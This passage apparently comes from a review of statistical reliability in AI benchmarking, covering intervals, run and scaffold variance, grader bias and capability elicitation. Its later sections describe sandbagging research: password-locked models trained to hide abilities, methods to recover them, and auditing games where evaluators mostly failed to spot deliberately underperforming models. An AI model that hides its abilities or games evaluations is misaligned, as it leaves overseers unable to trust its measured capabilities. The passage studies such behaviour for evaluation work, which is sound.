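The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For n tasks with one run each and an observed success rate p, the usual standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 30, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail.

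Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. The evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updates it with the results. After S successes on N tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For 30 successes on 30 tasks, the 95% interval starts at 88.8%, compared with 88.6% for the Wilson interval, an older formula that needs no prior. The same arithmetic applies to failures, so a model that fails all 30 tasks in a test of dangerous abilities might still succeed on about 11% of similar tasks.

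The usual intervals are too narrow in general, and perfect scores are an extreme case. In simulations with 100 tasks and true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

Both sides agree that evaluators should report uncertainty and account for groups and pairs of results, and that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold and there are thousands of tasks. Miller recommends it for tests with a large number of questions and uses it in an illustrative table for HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Bowyer and colleagues reply that it's hard to know in advance how many tasks are enough, so evaluators may as well use methods that work for any number of tasks.

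For HumanEval, the choice makes little difference. If a model solves 137 of the 164 problems, the usual interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%. The objection matters most when a test is small or scores are near 0 or 100%, as in many safety tests and nearly saturated benchmarks. Neither formula helps if the 30 tasks are near-copies of each other.

### How much of the variance comes from the runs

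The intraclass correlation is the variance between tasks divided by the sum of that variance and the run variance. It is 0 in suite A, 1 in suite B and one third in Miller's example. When it is high, a single run gives a lot of information about which tasks the model can do.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question 64 times to measure the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, and eight model set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They concluded that the estimate settles after 8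 to 16 runs on GAIA's two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. On that level, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight, 0.31 with 32 and 0.30 with 64.

Much of that fall probably comes from how they calculated it. They computed the variance between tasks from each task's observed average, which contains some run noise when there are few runs. Working backwards from the 64-run figures, this effect alone would produce about 0.48 with two runs, 0.35 with eight and 0.31 with 32. Subtracting the noise could probably give a similar estimate from fewer runs, but it would still be rough because the hardest level has only 26 questions.

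A higher intraclass correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a more consistent model. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5's correlation of 0.63 was twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues describe as an improvement in consistency. But their figures imply that the average variance between runs of the same task also doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o's runs varied little because it scored only 6.6%, failing most tasks nearly every time. GPT-5 scored 44.2%, and its correlation was higher because the variance between tasks grew even faster than the variance between runs.

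It's clearer to report the variance within each question separately from the variance between questions. The statistical models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) make this possible. In an example from NIST, which published the report, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about a table of penguins and on questions about logical fallacies. Results on each penguin question were more consistent than results on each fallacy question, but they varied more from one penguin question to another.

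### How many runs before a ranking holds

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompt styles. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. Adding a second run removed about 83% of these reversals, even though going from one run to three reduced the standard error of the scores by only about 5%. One explanation is that differences between problems cause much of the error in each score but largely cancel in a paired comparison, where the models attempt the same problems.

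The 83% is probably too optimistic because the study treated the three-run ranking as correct, and that ranking included the runs being checked. Two runs make up two thirds of the data behind the ranking, so they would tend to agree with it even if three new runs gave a different order.

*Business Arena* (2026), in which agents run a business with $80,000 of starting capital, avoids this problem. It ran 15 models ten times each, randomly split each model's runs into two sets of five, and ranked the models on each set. Across 50,000 such splits, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical orders. They agreed on the top three models in 98.7% of splits.

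*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models three times on 555 tasks in simulated business software. The rankings were similar each time, with correlations between rounds of 0.87 to 0.93. Gemini 3.8 Flash always came first, but GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth to joint second and then third. The standard deviations of the models' scores across rounds ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points. These differences are weak evidence that some models are steadier than others, because a standard deviation from three rounds is very imprecise. Chance alone could produce about that range if every model's true standard deviation were 1.2 points.

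In two of the rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved exactly 480 tasks. It had gained 15 tasks and lost 15 others.

Telling apart agents with similar scores takes many more runs. For agents with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. These numbers assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they apply only to performance on the benchmark's 500 tasks.

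### Which population?

Estimates of a model's performance on a wider class of tasks assume that the test's tasks were drawn at random from a defined population, but they rarely are. *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, adapted tasks from five earlier applications and 22 public workflow examples, and kept only scenarios that fit its format.

The mix of tasks affects the score. The benchmark has 125 customer-support tasks, on which the 16 models averaged 56%, and 41 onboarding tasks, on which they averaged 90%. With every task weighted equally, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.6% in the first round and Claude Opus 5 came second. With each of the nine business areas weighted equally, Gemini scored 87.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second. The right weighting depends on the work someone wants the model to do, so more runs can't determine it.

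SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. Qiu chose projects with equal probability, then tasks within them, and found average scores 3 to 4 points lower than on the full set of 500 tasks, where large projects count for more. Both weightings are reasonable ways to define a population of software problems.

For most public benchmarks, the confidence interval shows how much the score might change if the same builders produced another batch of tasks from the same sources in the same way. It doesn't include error from the choice of sources.

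## Varying prompts, scaffolds and providers

A confidence interval from repeated runs and new tasks usually describes a model tested with one prompt, scaffold, provider and grading method. Any bias from that setup starts to average out only when the evaluator samples setups as well as tasks.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, because popular testing libraries differ on both. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found that the differences weren't statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and that scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Switching scaffolds had a clearer effect, moving GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15.

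### Providers, and models that change under the same name

Scores varied most across providers, the companies that host models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI chart in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored from around 80% to below 40% on GPQA Diamond across 15 providers.

Failed requests probably account for much of that gap. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a wrong answer, which it normally doesn't do for its published results. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Mancer and AtlasCloud, the two providers that The Decoder names as scoring below 40%, are both on Epoch AI's list of those that returned empty or cut-off answers. A customer of either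 company would have had the same trouble, so the low score fairly describes the service, but it is little evidence of what GLM-4.6 can do.

Providers also change what they serve without changing its name. Epoch AI found that providers handled GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than established models, and notes that new releases often have bugs that providers fix over time. A model tested in its first week and again three months later may therefore seem to improve although nobody has retrained it. Averaging the two scores doesn't give a better estimate of either version of the service. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks on each date can show that something changed, but not whether it was the model, the hosting software or the evaluator's own testing software. METR, for example, has replaced its testing software.

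Repeating a request may not produce a new answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same requests to language models several times to measure how much their answers varied. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service between the researcher and the models was returning stored copies of earlier answers. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly consistent.

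### How much wording matters

In 2023, prompt wording looked like a serious obstacle to stable estimates. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, not their meaning, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format's performance with one model correlated only weakly with its performance with another, so any fixed format might favour some models.

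Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods made models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. On multiple-choice tests, the automatic scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options instead of reading its written answer. Under this scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

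The averages are stable, but results on some individual questions change with the wording. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings.

Newer results also suggest that the scorer causes some of the variation. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, but their scorer read only the first character of the output. Accuracy fell by 72 to 88%, and four of the five models did worse than random guessing. Searching the same outputs for a final answer recovered 94% of the loss. Without the reasoning prompt, wording still had a large effect on some models' scores. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst wording was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and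 50 for Mistral-7B. Across ten models, the gap was not reliably related to model size. Scoring may still explain some of these gaps, since the largest, 92 points, was for a model trained to reason before it answers.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that prompt wording had little effect on MMLU scores. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimate. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

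*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that rewording prompts without changing their meaning still affects scores and rankings, including for large models and reasoning models. Messing cites its estimate that such changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance. The gap between that estimate and 2.7% probably reflects different tasks, models and kinds of rewording. Wording seems to change a strong model's average score much less than people feared in 2023, as long as the scorer recognises correct answers in any form.

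### Inferring ability from reworded tasks

Jo and Wilson start from a theory of what a score contains. They take classical test theory's true score and random error and, for each question, add an effect of its particular wording:

result = true performance + wording effect + random error

If true performance is defined as the average over all natural ways of asking a question, the wording effects average zero by definition. But a benchmark normally asks each question in only one way. The data would be the same if true performance were five points higher and the wording effect five points lower, so no number of repeated runs can separate the two. Adding questions may not help, because if the same people wrote them all in a similar style, the wording effects may all push the score in the same direction.

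Their remedy is to generate many rewordings of each question, average the results within each question and then average over the questions. They compute the confidence interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings. In 38 of 56 pairings of a small open model with a task, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. The largest gap for the two GPT-4.1 models they tested was 8 points.

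Asking every question in 20 ways takes many queries, so Jo and Wilson also propose an adaptive test. It treats ability as a latent quantity and uses each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, both estimated beforehand from other models' results. The test starts with a rough estimate of the new model's ability. It then picks the question whose answer should improve that estimate most, usually one that separates models well and that the new model has about an even chance of getting right. It asks that question in all its wordings, updates the estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

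The adaptive test needed between 4% and 27% of the questions to reach a precision comparable to the full reworded benchmark's. But with 20 wordings per question, it makes between 0.8 and 5.4 times as many requests as one pass through the original benchmark. It also depends on the assumed relation between ability and success. If a language model writes the rewordings, as GPT-4.1-mini did for GPQA, they may share a style, which would bring back the original problem.

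### What changing the scaffold does

Some of the largest reported scaffold effects appear in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons run each combination only once, and that the scaffolds may not be equally well connected to the benchmark. They cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In their own study, they ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model and scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching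 models changed 26%.

No scaffold was best for every model, but a few pairings of model and scaffold stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. When the model hit the length limit for a single response, OpenCode didn't ask it to continue, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two scaffolds on the hardest tasks.

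*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and found a similar pattern. The scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, while the models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, and three models each came first in at least one scaffold.

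In the restaurant task, for example, nearly every attempt chose the right restaurant, but the answer also had to name the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed only that requirement in eight of nine attempts with the Codex scaffold and in one of nine with OpenClaw.

Scaffolds have small effects on average but sometimes large effects on particular models. Statisticians call these model-specific effects interactions. They matter most for rankings, because a scaffold that lowered every model's score by five points would leave their order unchanged.

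### Working out how many setups are enough

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, accounts for all these choices in one calculation. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a score comes from a sample of conditions, and the evaluator wants to know how well it would hold across the universe of conditions that might have been used. The evaluator therefore has to define that universe first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that reliability depends on what is being compared, the universe of conditions and the evaluation's design, as well as on the benchmark itself.

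The next step is a pilot study in which the model attempts every task under every combination of prompt and scaffold, and every grader scores every output. If the averages for different scaffolds vary more than chance would produce, the excess is the variance due to scaffolds. The same method gives the variances due to tasks, prompts and graders. Each combination needs repeated runs, because with only one, a scaffold that suits a particular task looks the same as a lucky attempt.

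The final step predicts the error of any planned evaluation by dividing each variance by the number of conditions sampled. Take the following invented variances, in squared percentage points: 1,600 between tasks, 4 between prompts, 25 between scaffolds, 9 between graders and 900 between runs. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the score is

1,600 ÷ tasks + 4 ÷ prompts + 25 ÷ scaffolds + 9 ÷ graders + 900 ÷ runs

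and its square root is the standard error:

| Tasks | Prompts | Scaffolds | Graders | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4,000 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 400 | 4.0 |

Running ten times as many tasks in a single setup barely reduces the error. In the third row, every task runs in all ten combinations of prompt and scaffold. In the last row, each task runs once, with the tasks divided evenly among the combinations. This takes a tenth as many runs as the third row and is almost as precise.

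The formula also shows when a target is out of reach. A standard error of 3 points means a total variance of 9, and using a single grader contributes that much by itself. With four prompts, ten scaffolds and four graders, 800 tasks run once each would be enough to reach the target.

An evaluator who stayed with one setup and 4,000 tasks would see none of this in the data. The usual formula from the previous section would give a standard error of 0.8 points, but the error in the average over setups is 6.2. Messing found the same problem in an experiment in which language models judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the better answer. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them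 around the wrong value.

Effects common to all models cancel when models are compared, so the evaluator uses the interactions instead. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models in six scaffolds, and estimated that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in a single scaffold, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but they overlapped for all 16 once the scaffold variance was included.

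The method treats scaffolds as random draws from a wider set, which is doubtful when an evaluator picks a few popular ones. It also needs more scaffolds than most studies include. With five scaffolds and normally distributed effects, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### Graders that share an error

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can affect the results more than any other part of the setup. On a safety benchmark called AILuminate, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score to differences between three graders and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

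Anand worked out what this means for comparing systems. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems. A single grader may be generous to one system and harsh on another, and adding questions doesn't cancel that. As the number of questions grows, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + system-by-grader variance)

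On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine graders that included some weak or outdated ones, and 0.80 for a panel of six current models. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 graders like those in the first panel, or five like those in the second. In a matched comparison, replacing a generic 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of graders needed from 18 to 3.

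Asking graders which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, nearly removing it. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That gap is larger than the typical 7-point improvement claimed in the published comparisons Anand collected. Running every comparison in both orders corrects for this bias, whereas adding graders would not if they all prefer the first answer.

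Graders can share other biases. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so five graders from one family provide less independent evidence than five from different families. Finding an error that all the graders share requires an outside check, such as human grades or questions with known answers. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the three leading competitors. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of 290 decisions without seeing the model's verdicts.

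Graders are more reliable when they only have to match an answer to a known solution. Hua and colleagues gave the grader the correct answer, and replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini changed most models' ARC-Challenge scores by less than a quarter of a point.

### One setup for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in the same setup or to give each one the setup that suits it. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks that finding out what the best systems can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. It also warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes comparisons harder and risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

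A standard scaffold keeps differences in how much work went into each scaffold from affecting scores, but it can still favor some models over others. If *ShellBench* had used only the scaffold Pi, GPT-6 Astra would have beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points. If it had used only Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, Fable would have won by 7.6. Training can widen such gaps. Liu and Han cite models that were trained on records from one scaffold and lost as much as 29 points when run in others.

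Tailoring the scaffold to the model also biases results, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five scaffolds suited a model equally well and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the five would overstate the true score by about 1.7 points on average. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds, avoids this by choosing the scaffold on some tasks and measuring the gain on others. It also keeps tasks with the same grading template on the same side of the split, so that a scaffold can't benefit from a template it was chosen on.

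A company that has settled on one scaffold needs scores from that scaffold. For a claim about the models themselves, an average over several scaffolds seems better than results from a single standard scaffold or each model's best result, because it doesn't depend on which standard someone picked or how long each developer searched for a good one. The average may still understate the capability of a model that people will only use in its developer's own software.

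## Searching for the best a model can do

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities try to find a model's best performance, or ceiling, rather than its average over several scaffolds, because an attacker using the model to break into a company's network, for example, will choose whichever setup works best.

In this search, evaluators learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model breaks into a test network once, and they confirm that it didn't cheat, they know that it can do so. A failure shows only that one attempt, in one setup, didn't work.

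### What sixty failures rule out

Suppose a model fails a task in all 60 attempts. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of failed runs gives approximately the same bound.

Success rates far below 5% can still matter. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 94% chance of failing all 60 runs, yet someone who made 10,000 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that 10,000 attempts had less than a 5% chance of producing a success, an evaluator would need to see about 580,000 failures in a row. How much such low rates matter depends on how easily the task can be retried. A person searching for a software flaw on their own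 computer can retry for as long as they can pay, while a failed attack on a live network may alert its owners.

The bound also applies only to the setup that produced the failures. A better prompt might succeed, and sixty runs with one prompt can't rule that out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) accepts any reasonable prompt that brings a capability out, but not one that supplies the ability itself, such as a translation prompt that includes a French–English dictionary.

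### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The easiest thing to try is a different prompt. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems when given only the question, and 96.4% when also given a short instruction to reason step by step, which cut its errors from 79 to 48. A more elaborate prompt had worked best on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 it did no better than the question alone, so evaluators can't assume that the best prompt for one model will suit the next.

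The effects of tools and scaffolds are hard to separate, because the scaffold supplies the tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds. On the harder of two sets of questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap. Both of the better scaffolds for Opus made it plan first, but they also offered a web search tool where the basic scaffold had a browser, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from a better scaffold than the two weaker Anthropic models did.

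More specialised scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, two commercial products that each developer had tuned to its own models, and found no significant improvement in time horizon over METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. These products are mostly used by people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

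METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then measures the model on separate tasks, so that a lucky choice of scaffold doesn't inflate the score.

### Do scores level off as budgets grow?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of repeated attempts and larger token budgets. The research was done for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and its best answer counted. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger token budget, which is in that benchmark's own points.

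| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
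| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because every new submission uses tokens, so the gains can't be added. The FrontierMath figures are also rough, since they come from only 12 problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Both figures overstate what a user without the answers would gain on exam questions, because even the smaller one gives credit for correct answers that the model later abandoned. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so results with feedback are probably the better guide to a model's hacking ability.

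McFadyen and colleagues say a score has levelled off if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range, which is less than 0.3 points over the final doubling. By this rule, all six models' scores had levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens but were still rising on Terminal-Bench at 10 million. On AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. However, the rule is so sensitive that, with 86 Terminal-Bench tasks and five runs of each, two late successes are enough for a score to count as still rising.

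The evidence for continued growth is strongest in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On two simulated networks that require long chains of steps, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

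According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

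On METR's software tasks, by contrast, a preliminary estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled the model's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all, so extra spending soon stops helping. Some of Cunningham's colleagues at METR are less sure. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, METR researchers recall expecting scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off quickly. A single long attempt typically does level off, but scores kept rising when the researchers added separate attempts and took the best result.

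These findings may be compatible. METR's check used one model from November 2025, and AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, as they can in hacking. Many software benchmarks also end runs far too early to settle the question. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which tests whether models can rebuild whole programs, notes that such benchmarks often limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

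### Scoring against cost

In a review of possible metrics, METR (2026) points out that if a score never levels off, there is no plateau score to estimate. A score at one fixed budget always exists, but it doesn't show how the model would score with a larger budget. METR therefore also considers measures that use the whole relationship between spending and results.

One of these is the expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) defines as the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Agents currently tend to do better than people below that budget and worse above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training time of a small language model. It used interviews with two frequent contributors and a language model's estimates to put the cost of human labour at about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. If an agent reached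 a 1.2% improvement before spending $3,000 and then stopped improving, its expenditure horizon would be $3,000, because a person would be expected to match it for that price.

The actual horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best time so far will set new records through luck alone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The test did not include newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

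The expenditure horizon avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but it depends on an estimate of human costs that METR itself calls highly uncertain. It also stops working once agents beat people at every budget.

For dangerous capabilities, Irregular's "cost per success" is closer to what an attacker would want to know. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a task the model solves once in 1,000 attempts costs about $10,000 per success. Sixty runs would probably not reveal this ability, but a criminal group could easily afford $10,000.

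Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggests that part of the growth in METR's time horizons may come from rising spending on computing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responds to similar concerns that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. Both could be right, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

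### Fine-tuning and deliberately hidden abilities

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is a more powerful way to search. Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Anyone who downloads an open model can attempt the same. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach that level either, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

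A low score after fine-tuning is reassuring only if fine-tuning would have revealed the ability had the model possessed it. Researchers can test this by hiding a known level of ability in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with the models' performance with it.

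On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems could also recover ability on others. But when the examples were often wrong, the researchers could not fully recover the ability, however many they used. This is worrying because a model may one day have abilities that no person can demonstrate well.

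Hofstätter and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that fine-tuning recovered models' hidden abilities but adjusting their internal activity did not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Le and colleagues changed the adjustment so that it copied part of the activity seen when the model answered honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, without retraining. It failed on models locked by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity again at every step. The method also needs a few examples of the model in its honest state, which an evaluator may not have. Fine-tuning was still the most widely used approach in November 2026, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions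 on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by not telling the searchers which models were underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A second team spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading their output and inspecting their internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. In the next phase, the second team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but training on examples from other tasks didn't work. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but a smaller one for estimating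 the best a model can do, because the evaluator then mainly needs the higher score.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities without having been deliberately trained to. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the same search would work on the second kind of model.

### When a score stops rising

In these experiments, an evaluator using ordinary prompts could have run a locked model thousands of times and seen its score settle at the weaker model's level, because every run repeated a method that couldn't find the hidden ability. Training the model on one example would then have raised the score sharply.

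A model can also score below its best without deliberately hiding its ability. On HealthBench, larger token budgets added almost nothing, but letting models resubmit raised the share of answers above the researchers' pass mark by 14 percentage points, mostly by the third submission. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but the METR researchers note that some models stop after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tend to score higher, but extending the limit to twenty hours would probably change little for those models unless an evaluator got them to keep working.

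Limits on the number of steps and poor handling of long histories can also make a score level off too soon. AISI says that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results in hacking tests. Its later runs improved, but they used both newer models and a tool that condensed earlier work so the agent could continue, and AISI can't say precisely how much each contributed.

Evaluators can test their own search by hiding a known ability in a similar model and asking the same team to find it with the same time and money. If the team fails, a score that has stopped rising on the real model is weak evidence that the model can do no better.

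### Models that recognise a test

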